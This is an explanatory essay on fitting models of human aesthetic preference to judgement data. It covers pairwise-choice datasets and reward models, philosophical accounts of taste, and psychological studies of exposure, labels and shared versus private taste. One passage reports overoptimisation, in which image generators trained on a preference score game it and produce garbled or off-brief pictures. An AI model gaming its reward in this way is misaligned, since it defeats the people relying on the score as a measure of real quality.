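# Learning human aesthetic preferences from data: how far a model of taste can match the experience it stands for

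## What is being learned, and what stands in for it

Learning aesthetic preferences from data means fitting a statistical model to people's judgements of pictures, texts or music, so that the model can score works nobody has judged yet. Developers use the scores to rank works, choose which images a generator learns from, and train generators directly.

A person asks an image generator for an oil painting of a harbour at dusk, and it shows her two pictures side by side. The one on the left moves her, and she looks at it for a while before clicking "prefer left". A research team pools her click with several hundred thousand others and fits a model that predicts which of two pictures people will choose. Engineers then adjust the generator over many rounds until its pictures score higher on that model.

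For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which users typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one and the user chose again. The team used 583,747 such choices by 4,375 users to train PickScore, a function that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare the outputs of competing generators. They then used the model's score, along with other signals, to train two generators.

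### The four links

Something can go wrong at each of the four steps in the sequence: experience to judgement, judgement to dataset, dataset to model, and model to optimised output.

*Aesthetic experience* is what a person perceives and feels while attending to a work or a scene, and it is what the learned score should stand for. An *aesthetic judgement* is what she reports about that experience, whether as a rating, a verdict in words or a choice between two items (a *pairwise comparison*). Her *preference* is the disposition to choose one picture over the other, and her choice is evidence of it. The choice doesn't show how strongly the picture moved her or why she chose it. She may have picked one picture of a harbour because the boat in the other had a bent mast. Sometimes what a choice means also depends on the instructions. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), annotators compared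 images under a strict order of priority, with match to the prompt first, then structural distortion, then texture, and aesthetic appeal last, so their choices reflect appeal only when the two images tie on the first three.

The people who build a preference dataset decide who votes and on what. Kirstain and colleagues recruited through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and banned users who judged unreasonably fast. Another image dataset, HPD v2, uses the choices of 57 annotators, according to a comparison in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026). Mistakes in assembling the data also matter. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) audited their pilot set of 250 pairs and found the preferred item in slot A 95.6% of the time, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored very well.

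A *preference model* is a model trained on human judgements to score items; when its score trains another model, researchers call it a reward model. PickScore and the model of Ban and colleagues both turn scores into choices in the same way. If the left image has score *a* and the right image score *b*, the probability that a person picks the left is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. This scale measures how reliably people choose one picture over another. Intensity drops out. If everybody slightly prefers the left picture, its score runs far ahead; if it overwhelms half the voters while the other half narrowly prefer the right, the two pictures come out equal. Standard models of this kind also ignore who is judging.

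The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. The *proxy-target gap* is the difference between what the score ranks highly and what people value in experience. The gap may be harmless while the score is only used to describe pictures, but it matters more once a generator is optimised to raise it. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept climbing while actual quality soon levelled off and then fell, a pattern that researchers call *overoptimisation*. The faults included garbled text that no prompt had requested and photorealism where the prompt wanted a cartoon. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an early case on the prompt "four wolves in the park", though the evidence was a drop in a second learned score, not a human judgement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image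 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that common image rewards all fail to penalise structural artefacts. Developers now plan for overoptimisation. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes adjusting the weights of several reward models during training so that no single one would dominate.

A score can also shape pictures before any such training begins. LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, sorted billions of images by a learned aesthetic score. According to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), developers commonly fine-tune generators on the 1.2 billion image-text pairs that scored 4.5 or more, which excludes lower-scoring pictures from that stage.

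### Liking, beauty and good art

The click does not show whether the person likes a picture, finds it beautiful, or thinks it is good art, and these judgments can differ for the same object. Scott Alexander's essay *Contra Everyone On Taste*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. A museum visitor is awed by a Renaissance-style sculpture, then reads on the placard that a man from Ohio made it around 1995 and sold mass-produced copies to rich dentists. The sculpture looks the same, and she may still find it beautiful. But she now ranks it low as art because it repeats a style five centuries old, and she no longer likes it because her awe embarrasses her. If asked to rate it out of ten, she could honestly give a different score for each judgment.

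Alexander thinks the placard should not count. If art has the power to move people, he argues, it is strange to care who made it first, and he would like critics to judge art blind, as in drug trials. He is answering the writer Frank Lantz, who thinks a work's meaning depends on the situation that produced it and on the works around it. Lantz's example is Paul Klee's *Angelus Novus*, which prompted a famous passage by Walter Benjamin on history as a single catastrophe. Alexander admires the passage but was disappointed by the picture, which he finds neither beautiful nor charming. He thinks its status as art comes from the conversation around it. Developers who give a preference model only a prompt and an image have in effect taken Alexander's side, since nothing in the input distinguishes a Michelangelo from a perfect copy.

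Confusing beauty with artistic success has measurable effects. *Position* (2025), a paper on how uniform aesthetic rewards narrow artistic expression, tested the preference model HPSv3 on photographs with deliberately harsh or unattractive qualities. HPSv3 scored them well below clean generated images that missed the theme, even when the prompt asked for those qualities. The comparison assumes these qualities are all intentional because the photographs come from professional platforms. That won't always be true, but the model's preference for polish is clear enough.

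### What would count as a correct prediction

Suppose 70 of 100 people choose the left of two pictures, and a preference model picks it too. Whether the model is right depends on what a judgement of taste is about.

The simplest answer is that taste is a private response. Hume set out this view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before arguing against it. On this view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people with different sentiments about one object are all right, and looking for its real beauty is as fruitless as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter. The model is then right about 70 people and wrong about 30, and no further fact could show either group to be mistaken. Since a prediction can be correct only about a particular person, it has to be tested against that person's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this by taking the 631 Pick-a-Pic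 users with the most recorded choices, holding back 50 pairs from each, and checking each user's personal model against that user's own clicks. If taste is private, each person has a separate gap between proxy and target, and how much these gaps differ has to be measured.

The private view also helps explain a surprising result. PickScore scored 70.5% at matching users' choices and human annotators scored 68.0%, a difference of about a dozen pairs in a test set of 500. Kirstain and colleagues describe the model as superhuman, but add that the annotators, who were their own friends and colleagues, did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. The model therefore predicted a user's choices better than strangers did, which is a much weaker claim than saying it has better taste.

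Hume thought that nobody holds the private view consistently. Anyone who declared the minor poet John Ogilby the equal of Milton would seem as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife. Some works, Homer's above all, have kept their admirers through every change of climate, government, religion and language, and Hume inferred that certain qualities naturally please people when nothing interferes. Much does interfere, which he illustrates with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, delicacy of taste is the ability to detect what is really there. A true judge also needs good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and Hume calls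 the joint verdict of such judges "the true standard of taste and beauty".

By that standard, the 70 votes are weak evidence of quality. Hume held that most people lack at least one of the five qualities, so if the practised judges are among the 30, both the majority and the model are wrong. He also distrusted first impressions, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies a first reading and florid beauties please at once but soon pall. This is a problem for any dataset of quick clicks. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of models on pooled human ratings, as an industrial version of Hume's standard. The comparison works only if the raters are true judges, and the paper presumes that they are experts. Kirstain and colleagues screened their users for haste and misuse, but this does not test for delicacy. Wu and colleagues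 come closer to Hume's standard. They define taste as telling good from bad under a written rubric of craft, coherence and fitness to the brief. They accept only expert labels, though their panel had just three members, and they warn against treating what people engage with as what is good.

The weak point of Hume's account, as he admitted, is how to identify good judges. If good judges are those who admire good works, and good works are those that good judges admire, the definition is circular. Hume replied that good sense, practice and freedom from prejudice are matters of fact, which people can investigate without first agreeing about any poem. Alexander raises a different doubt in Astral Codex Ten's *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*. Sophisticated people admired Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and would have laughed at it in 1950, and he concludes that expert taste behaves more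 like fashion, or the rules of a priesthood, than like knowledge. This is a strong objection to relying on a panel of experts convened this year, but a weaker one to Hume, who relied on admiration that outlasts fashion. However, nobody can collect that kind of label in time to train a model. Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are not errors. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard ranks these preferences. So even on his account, some comparisons between two works have more than one right answer.

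Kant drew a different distinction in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), between the agreeable and the beautiful. A man who calls Canary wine agreeable will accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*, but Kant thought it was nonsense to call a building beautiful "for me", because anyone who calls a thing beautiful demands that everyone take the same delight in it. The judgement still rests on feeling, and no rule or concept can prove it. The feeling must also be disinterested, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains as a pleasure that neither depends on a desire for the object nor produces one. Someone who chooses a harbour picture because it will fit a poster has not made a judgement of this kind.

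For Kant, someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree but does not predict that they will. The validity of the judgement does not rest on "a collection of votes". If someone does not find a poem beautiful, praise from a hundred people may make him doubt his judgement, but it cannot show him that the poem is beautiful, and if he joins in he may only be protecting his reputation. So a model that correctly predicts the 70 votes establishes a fact about people and nothing about the picture. Kant distinguishes "This rose is beautiful", which is a judgement of taste, from "roses in general are beautiful", which is a generalisation from many such judgements. A preference model is a very elaborate generalisation of this second kind. It may be accurate, and more votes would make it more accurate, but on Kant's account a person still has to look at the picture to judge whether it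 is beautiful.

### Taste without an answer key

This work is relevant to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, because many moral questions resemble the question of which of two pictures is better. Neither kind has an answer that can be looked up, whereas a program can check whether an image contains four wolves or whether the lettering on a sign is legible. Human judgement therefore has to serve as both the training signal and the test.

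Ban and colleagues used Arena votes both to train their preference model and to grade the generators. The retrained FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on the site's Elo scale, a rating computed from wins and losses, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The grading votes were new votes on new pictures, cast by people who did not know which generator had made which, so they could reveal whether a generator had merely learned to exploit the preference model. But if clicking fails to register how deeply a picture moves someone, or if a whole class of viewers never visits the site, the test has the same fault as the training data and cannot detect it.

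## From an experience to a recorded judgement

A woman spends ten minutes in front of a painting. She notices the drawing, then the colour, feels uneasy, remembers her grandmother's kitchen and leaves in a better mood. A preference dataset records this experience as a number, a click or a few sentences, and each format loses something different.

### Ratings, comparisons and critiques

A rating records how much a viewer liked a picture. If she gives one picture 6 out of 7 and another 3, the difference gives some indication of how much more she liked the first, which a click would not. But the scale doesn't define how much feeling a point stands for. Two people who like a picture equally may rate it 6 and 4, and the same person may rate it differently later. Researchers can subtract each person's average rating to make raters comparable, but this also removes any real difference in how often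 pictures move them.

A single rating also combines responses that a person felt separately, and nobody records how much each one contributed. Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, points out that a listener can enjoy the tempo of a piece, its harmony or the skill of the player, and can even savour the sadness it brings. The rating also depends on what the question asks. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, measures liking a painting and being moved by it separately. In three of her studies, people found abstract paintings more moving when the paintings spontaneously brought back a personal memory. A developer who asks only about liking can't work out afterwards which pictures moved people, or why.

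A pairwise comparison avoids the problem of personal scales, since a generous voter is generous to both pictures. But it discards the level of the judgement as well as its intensity. Someone who would have rated two pictures 9 and 8 out of ten makes the same click as someone who would have rated them 3 and 2. The formula that turns scores into choices also ignores the level. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves the predicted probability unchanged. Comparisons alone can therefore rank pictures, but they can't show where on the scale a picture becomes worth looking at, so a generator's score could rise steadily while its pictures became only slightly less tedious.

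Written critiques keep some of the reasons for a judgement. A critic can explain that she chose the left-hand harbour for its light and in spite of its clumsy boats. Her text is harder to compare with other people's, and a developer who wants a single training score has to compress it again. Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), students chose a poster to take home, some of them after writing down why they liked or disliked each one. Those who gave reasons were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a well-known painting, and some weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues think that people who explain themselves give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. If so, critiques are a biased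 sample of what mattered to the viewer, and collecting more of them would not correct the bias.

### What repeated viewing does to liking

All three formats usually record a judgement made at a single moment, often a few seconds after the viewer first saw the work. Psychologists have good reason to doubt that this moment is typical, because people come to like a thing more just from having encountered it before, even if they don't remember it (the *mere exposure effect*).

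In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure* (2003), the psychologist James Cutting tested whether people prefer pictures they have seen more often. He matched 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures by painter, style, rough date and subject. To estimate how often people might have seen each picture, he and an assistant searched the libraries of Cornell University and counted 4,232 reproductions in 980 books. He showed the pairs to 166 undergraduates, who preferred the more often reproduced picture 59% of the time. They claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the images, and recognition did not predict preference.

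Quality could explain this just as well, since publishers may print better pictures more often. In a further study by Cutting, children aged six to nine, who had seen little art, chose the more reproduced picture 51% of the time, no better than chance. In another, over 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed students the less reproduced picture of each of 51 pairs four times and the more reproduced one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. Students who had not had these showings chose the more reproduced picture 57% of the time. When 116 students who had seen them compared the same pairs, they chose it 48% of the time, so the preference had disappeared.

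Cutting's classroom result shows that exposure changes judgements, but it doesn't quite establish his conclusion that exposure accounts for the preferences without any contribution from quality. Quality could still play a part, as he concedes. His pictures were also all by respected painters, so the study couldn't show how familiarity affects judgements of bad pictures.

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) took up that question. It used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise, to represent bad art, and paintings by the Victorian John Everett Millais to represent good art. According to a press release on the study, *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others during seven weeks of classes, then rated how much they liked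 each of the 60 images on a ten-point scale. Both the release and the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* report that students liked the Kinkades less after more exposure. For Millais, the release reports no significant change, but in the Leeds article a member of the team says that students liked his paintings more after exposure.

Meskin compares the effect to drinking badly made ale, whose faults may not be apparent at the first sip but are after a few glasses. On this reading, repeated viewing lets people see garish colour and stock imagery that they missed at first. The idea is attractive and close to Hume's remark that florid beauties soon pall. But the experiment used only one painter, Kinkade, to represent bad art, and the researchers chose him largely on their own judgement and that of critics. Students may also have tired of his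 pictures because they resemble one another, rather than because they are bad.

The team's blog post, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (2013), shows how easily the argument could become circular. While preparing follow-up experiments, they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but dropped him because his pictures grew on them. By their test, a painter whom people come to like isn't bad. If researchers select bad art this way, finding that people like it less with exposure confirms very little.

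In Smith's dissertation, seeing abstract paintings repeatedly did not make viewers like them more or find them more moving, and after three repetitions viewers rated them as less moving. The effect of seeing a work again therefore seems to depend on the work and on what viewers are asked, so a fixed adjustment for familiarity cannot correct a first impression.

These experiments don't show whether exposure changes the experience of a picture or only the judgement of it. A familiar Monet may really look better to the student who prefers it, or it may look the same and she mistakes the ease of recognising it for a merit of the picture. She would make the same choice in both cases. If people's choices reflect how often they have seen a kind of image, a preference model trained on those choices will learn to reward what has already been widely reproduced, whichever explanation is right.

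### The same picture under another label

Labelling experiments change what viewers believe about a picture without changing the picture. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, generated 200 paintings and kept 94 that people could not reliably identify as AI-made. In their first experiment, 65 people saw 40 of these paintings in side-by-side pairs, one labelled "human-created" and the other "AI-generated". The researchers swapped the labels between groups, so each painting appeared equally often under both. On a seven-point scale of liking, the paintings averaged 5.29 when labelled as human work and 4.87 when labelled as AI work.

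The next experiment, with 126 students, tested when the gap arises. One group saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, and had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The other group looked for at least five seconds and thought about what the painting might mean. Paintings labelled "human" scored 0.11 points higher than those labelled "AI" in the hurried group and 0.45 points higher in the reflective group. Most of the increase came from the paintings labelled "AI", which averaged 5.27 in the hurried group and 4.79 in the reflective group, while those labelled "human" fell from 5.39 to 5.24.

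Wang and colleagues infer that the bias arises mostly when people try to make sense of a work, because viewers who believe that no artist meant anything by it find nothing to understand. The instructions weaken this inference, because the experimenters told the reflective group to consider the "intended creative meaning" of each painting and the hurried group to rate its visual appeal. An instruction to look for an intention would make the absence of an artist matter more, however long people looked. Even so, the result should worry anyone who collects quick clicks, since judgements made in three seconds differ systematically from those made after reflection.

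In a third experiment, with 127 people, a neutral description of about 30 words beside each painting narrowed the gap, mainly by making the paintings more interesting. It did little for immediate pleasure. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), a review of the psychology of such judgements, reports that for human art, background information similarly raises non-experts' understanding and interest more than the pleasantness of the work.

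Other studies suggest that the size of the label effect depends on what the researcher asks. De Rooij's *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on AI labels, found a moderate negative effect on measures of knowledge and meaning, but only small ones on measures of perception and of emotion and value. The results varied considerably between studies. In *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence* (2025), people who believed that a set of artworks was human-made rated it 5.12 on average across all questions, while people who believed that AI had made it rated it 4.47. The groups differed clearly on liking, sincerity and how moving the works were, but only marginally on beauty.

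The design of the experiment also affects the recorded judgement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the two labels side by side probably enlarged their first result. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, try to explain contradictory findings in this field by whether viewers compare works directly or judge them separately. According to the literature review in *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* (2026), viewers show no systematic preference for human art when researchers hide who made the works.

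None of this shows whether the label changes what people feel or only what they are willing to say. Someone who objects to generators trained on artists' work without consent may give a picture a lower rating even if they enjoyed it as much as any other, and Wang and colleagues accept that some low ratings express such ethical views. The problem partly cancels out in datasets such as Pick-a-Pic, where users know that a generator made both pictures, so the belief can't favour either. But their choices may still be a poor guide to how people would judge the same pictures if they believed that a painter had made them.

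### Looking for the experience in brain and body

If reports are this sensitive to wording, exposure and labels, one alternative is to measure the experience more directly. In *The Brain on Art*, Vessel, Starr and Rubin (2012) scanned the brains of 16 people while they looked at 109 museum artworks and rated, from 1 to 4, how strongly each one moved them. In visual areas, activity rose steadily with the rating. In parts of the *default mode network*, a set of regions usually more active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander, activity was similar for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, then jumped for works rated 4. The participants disagreed widely about which works deserved a 4, so the jump didn't come from a few works that moved everyone.

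The scans suggest that being deeply moved differs in kind from moderate enjoyment and engages a person's sense of self. The ratings alone could not show this, because the step from 3 to 4 is the same size on the scale as the step from 1 to 2. Smith's finding about personal memories is consistent with this account. A model that learns from average ratings would rank a work that everybody rates 3 above one that half the viewers rate 4 and the other half 1, although only the second work produced the response that Vessel and colleagues were looking for.

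*The default-mode network represents aesthetic appeal that generalizes across visual domains* (Vessel, Isik and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier on each person's brain activity as they judged one type of image, such as artworks, and used it to predict their judgements of another, such as landscapes. The predictions worked with activity from the default mode network but not from higher visual areas, which suggests that the network carries a signal of appeal that doesn't depend on what the image shows. Starr proposes that intense aesthetic pleasure may come before, and perhaps trigger, a change in how the brain's main networks are configured, which would help people learn. This proposal is theoretical, and the 2012 and 2019 scans don't test it.

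Music researchers have studied chills for longer. Blood and Zatorre (2001), in *Intensely pleasurable responses to music correlate with activity in brain regions implicated in reward and emotion*, asked ten musically trained people each to bring a piece that reliably gave them chills. Each person's piece was also used as somebody else's comparison piece, so differences between the pieces could not explain the results. As people reported stronger chills, their heart rate and breathing changed, as did activity in brain regions that also respond to food and drugs. Researchers can also record bodily measures like these from moment to moment during a piece, whereas a rating at the end gives one number for the whole.

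In all of these studies, though, the researchers needed the participants' reports to know what they were measuring. Vessel and colleagues sorted their scans by rating, and the 2019 classifiers were trained on each person's own judgements. Without the ratings, activity in the default mode network could mean that a painting has moved someone deeply or that she is bored and daydreaming. Goosebumps are also ambiguous, since cold and fear cause them too, and many people are moved without getting them. A recording can reveal structure that ratings hide, such as the jump between 3 and 4, but researchers can't use it to overrule the reports wholesale, because they relied on those reports to interpret it. If the reports contain a bias that every participant shares, a measure calibrated on them will probably contain it too.

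### Verdicts without first-hand experience

"It's a beautiful film, though I haven't seen it" sounds odd, while "I hear it's a beautiful film" sounds normal. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called the intuition behind this the *acquaintance principle* in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). He held that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can hardly ever pass from one person to another. Kant gives a similar example of a man whom a hundred admirers of a poem cannot convince that it is beautiful.

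Philosophers defend the principle in two versions, which Robert Hopkins distinguishes in *How to Be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011) by what goes wrong when someone adopts another person's verdict. On the first, testimony can't provide knowledge that a work is beautiful. On the second, it can, but a norm forbids settling the question that way. The second version is weaker and easier to defend, because it allows that a friend with excellent taste knows something and can pass it on.

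Lost works are a problem for the strong version. Nobody alive has seen a painting by Apelles, yet it seems reasonable to believe ancient writers who said that his paintings were beautiful. Reproductions are also a problem, since most people know most famous paintings from photographs, and a defender has to explain why a photograph counts as acquaintance and a detailed description does not. People also book tickets and travel to other continents because of other people's verdicts. A defender can answer that these travellers only expect to find the place beautiful and haven't yet judged it to be so. That answer saves the principle, but it turns the principle into a claim about what counts as a "judgement" and leaves testimony as useful as before.

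Aaron Meskin, who later led the Kinkade experiment, argued in *Aesthetic Testimony* (2004) that verdicts about art are often wrong because of snobbery and inexperience, so people are right to be as careful with them as with any unreliable witness. C. Thi Nguyen gives a different explanation in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020). People want correct judgements, but they also value the activity of reaching them, much as someone doing a crossword wants the right answers but won't look them up. This explains why borrowing even a perfect critic's verdict would seem to miss the point.

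The exposure experiments raise a different problem for the principle. Participants did look at the pictures, but their judgements still shifted with how often they had looked. First-hand experience may be necessary for a judgement of taste, but it doesn't make the judgement reliable.

A language model that has read every review of a film but processed none of its frames relies entirely on testimony. On the strong version of the principle, it can't know that the film is beautiful. On the weaker version it might, and the norm would apply to a viewer who adopted its verdict as her own taste. On Meskin's account, whether it knows this depends on how good the reviewers were. An image model such as PickScore is a less clear case because it receives the picture itself, and only its standard comes from other people's clicks. Whether that could count as acquaintance depends on whether such a model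 has experiences, which can't be determined from its accuracy.

All of these positions are compatible with the model making predictions. Someone can forecast a film's audience score from its reviews, perhaps very well, without claiming to have judged the film. The difficulty comes when the reviewers share a mistake. If they all praised a dull film out of respect for its director, a person can watch it and disagree, but a model that has only their reviews has nothing to check them against.

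## Shared and private taste, and the limit they set on prediction

If one person rates a painting 6 and another rates it 3, they may have different tastes, or one of them might have answered differently the next day. A single round of ratings can't separate these explanations. Researchers therefore ask several people to rate the same items at least twice and split the variation in the answers into three parts. *Shared taste* is what people have in common, *private taste* is stable within one person but differs between people, and the rest is noise. The sizes of these parts limit how well any model can predict a person's judgement, however much data its developers collect.

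### Splitting the variation

The method treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + general appeal of the work + generosity of the rater + this rater's particular liking for this work + noise.

Suppose the average rating in a study is 4. One painting averages 5, so its general appeal is +1, and one rater averages 3.5, so her generosity is −0.5. Her expected rating for the painting is therefore 4.5. If she gives it 6, and 6 again a week later, the extra 1.5 counts as private taste. If she gives it 4 the second time, most of the extra was noise.

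Researchers then estimate how much each term varies across all the raters and works. These estimates are called variance components, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, used them to study how far people agree about attractive faces, and combined two of them in the *beholder index*:

private variance / (private variance + shared variance).

An index of 0 means people's ratings differ only because of noise and how generously each person rates, and an index of 1 means people share no taste. A second version of the index also counts differences in generosity as private taste, because they may reflect real differences in enjoyment.

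"Noise" here means any part of a rating that doesn't repeat when the same person rates the same work again. It includes slips and tiredness, but also real changes in how a person responds to a painting, perhaps because she is in a different mood or has already seen it. Noise can also look like private taste if a rater remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent.

### How much taste people share

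Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna. Each rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and did so again a week later. About half followed their own taste, and the private share in this group was about 75% for the art and 40% for the faces. (The two versions of the index gave 0.74 and 0.79 for art, and 0.36 and 0.44 for faces.)

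The other women had to ignore their own taste and guess how people in general would rate each item. Their average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste, but for the artworks the correlation was only 0.64. The participants evidently knew what other people find attractive in a face but had a much vaguer idea of what others like in abstract art. This may be because people share little taste in abstract art, or because non-experts rarely learn what others think of it.

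Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found that people agreed more about faces and natural landscapes than about paintings and architecture. People were about equally consistent with themselves in every domain, so carelessness can't explain the lower agreement about paintings. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the agreement from the 2018 study's open data by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The result was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 and 0.38 for the interiors and exteriors of buildings, and 0.31 for artworks.

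The proposed explanation is that faces and landscapes matter to everybody in similar ways. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018), people tend to like symmetrical faces, open views and water, but art and architecture have no such clear relevance to most people's lives, so preferences for them don't converge.

Bruder and colleagues tested whether this idea extends to voices. They recorded 22 trained Brazilian singers performing the same melodies as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, then speaking the words as if to an adult and as if to a baby. In Frankfurt, 62 people rated all 330 recordings twice. Listeners agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, and less about pop. The researchers had expected most agreement about lullabies, which exist across cultures, and least about opera, which depends on a specialised technique. Listeners also agreed more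 about speech to babies than about speech to adults, apparently because they shared a dislike of baby talk. The private share was lowest for speech to babies (59%) and highest for speech to adults (75%). Half the listeners liked opera, which may explain why they agreed about it, but the researchers thought of this only after seeing the result. So far, the theory about natural and man-made things has some support for pictures but not much for voices.

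### What changes the private share

The private share depends on the items as well as on the people. Shared taste looks larger when a study includes both dull and splendid pictures than when all the pictures are similar in quality, because everybody can agree about the extremes. Hönekopp warned of this, and Leder and colleagues used a pilot study to choose some artworks that were widely liked and others that were widely disliked. A more uniform set would probably have produced a private share above 75%. This matters for image generators, because two polished pictures made from the same prompt may differ mainly in ways that people disagree about.

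The private share of taste also depends on what people are asked. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, asked 50 art history students and 50 psychology students to rate abstract works by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter on 14 scales. The private share was 34% for how warm or cold a work seemed and 41% for how happy or sad, but 86% for liking and 97% for interest. So people can largely agree on how a picture looks and still disagree on whether they like it. A repeat of the study with 50 new participants gave similar results for liking and interest. According to *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, judgements of directly visible traits such as masculinity are mostly shared, while judgements of trustworthiness are mostly private. Using yes-or-no answers also increased the shared variance.

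Specker and colleagues tested Hume's view of trained judges by comparing art history students with psychology students. If Hume was right, the art history students should agree with one another more. The results are weak support for him. The art history students agreed more on liking, where their private share was 81%, against 91% for the psychology students, but they did not consistently agree more across all the scales. The study used only three artworks, and Specker and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact value of an index, which shifted noticeably on some scales when they repeated the study. The art history students also had less practice than the judges Hume had in mind.

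Bruder and colleagues found a clearer effect of expertise. Listeners with more musical experience agreed more closely with the group about singing (correlations of 0.33 to 0.40), though not about speech. Musical training may therefore make tastes more alike, at least within one tradition. However, the study measured agreement with the average listener, which is not Hume's standard.

Researchers can study twins to learn where private taste comes from. In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the ratings that 1,547 Australian twins had given to abstract images, scenes and faces. Differences between individuals, including how generously they rated overall, accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. People agreed more about scenes than about faces, whereas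 Vessel and colleagues found the reverse. This is another sign that such figures depend on the pictures chosen.

Bignardi and colleagues found that ratings of faces, scenes and abstract images correlated, on average, at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between fraternal twins and 0.54 between unrelated people. Even people with the same genes, and usually the same childhood home, agree only slightly more than strangers do, so a developer can't learn much more about one person's taste from her twin than from a stranger. These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5. The researchers also measured how closely each person's ratings matched the average person's. Genetic differences accounted for part of the variation in this measure for faces and scenes, but they found only environmental influences for abstract images.

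### The noise ceiling

A *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach, given the noise and disagreement in the judgements it is tested on. It can be calculated from the variance components. Let *s*, *p* and *e* be the fractions of variance due to shared taste, private taste and noise after removing differences in how generously people rate, so that *s* + *p* + *e* = 1.

A model that gives each work one score for everybody can at best learn the work's general appeal. This appeal has a variance of *s* and is unrelated to private taste and noise, so its covariance with a person's rating is also *s*. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √*s* for the appeal and 1 for the rating, gives a correlation of √*s*. A perfect model of one person would capture both the general appeal and her private taste, and would reach a correlation of √(*s* + *p*).

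If noise makes up 40% of the variance, stable taste makes up the other 60%. If three-quarters of stable taste is private, as in the abstract art study, the private part is *p* = 0.45 and the shared part is *s* = 0.15. A single population score can then correlate with one person's rating at no more than √0.15 = 0.39, while a perfect model of that person would reach √0.60 = 0.77. If 40% of stable taste is private, as for faces, *s* = 0.36 and the limit for a population score rises to √0.36 = 0.60.

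The 40% noise figure is an assumption. Leder and colleagues measured less noise, about 27% for the artworks. For the voices, listeners' first and second ratings correlated at only 0.49 on average, so about half of the variance was noise. The table compares the assumed cases with ceilings calculated from Leder and colleagues' variance components for women who followed their own taste. The calculation leaves out small differences between the two sessions.

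| Case | Shared | Private | Noise | Ceiling, one score for everybody | Ceiling, perfect model of one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed noise, 75% private | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Assumed noise, 40% private | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Leder and colleagues, abstract art | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Leder and colleagues, faces | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

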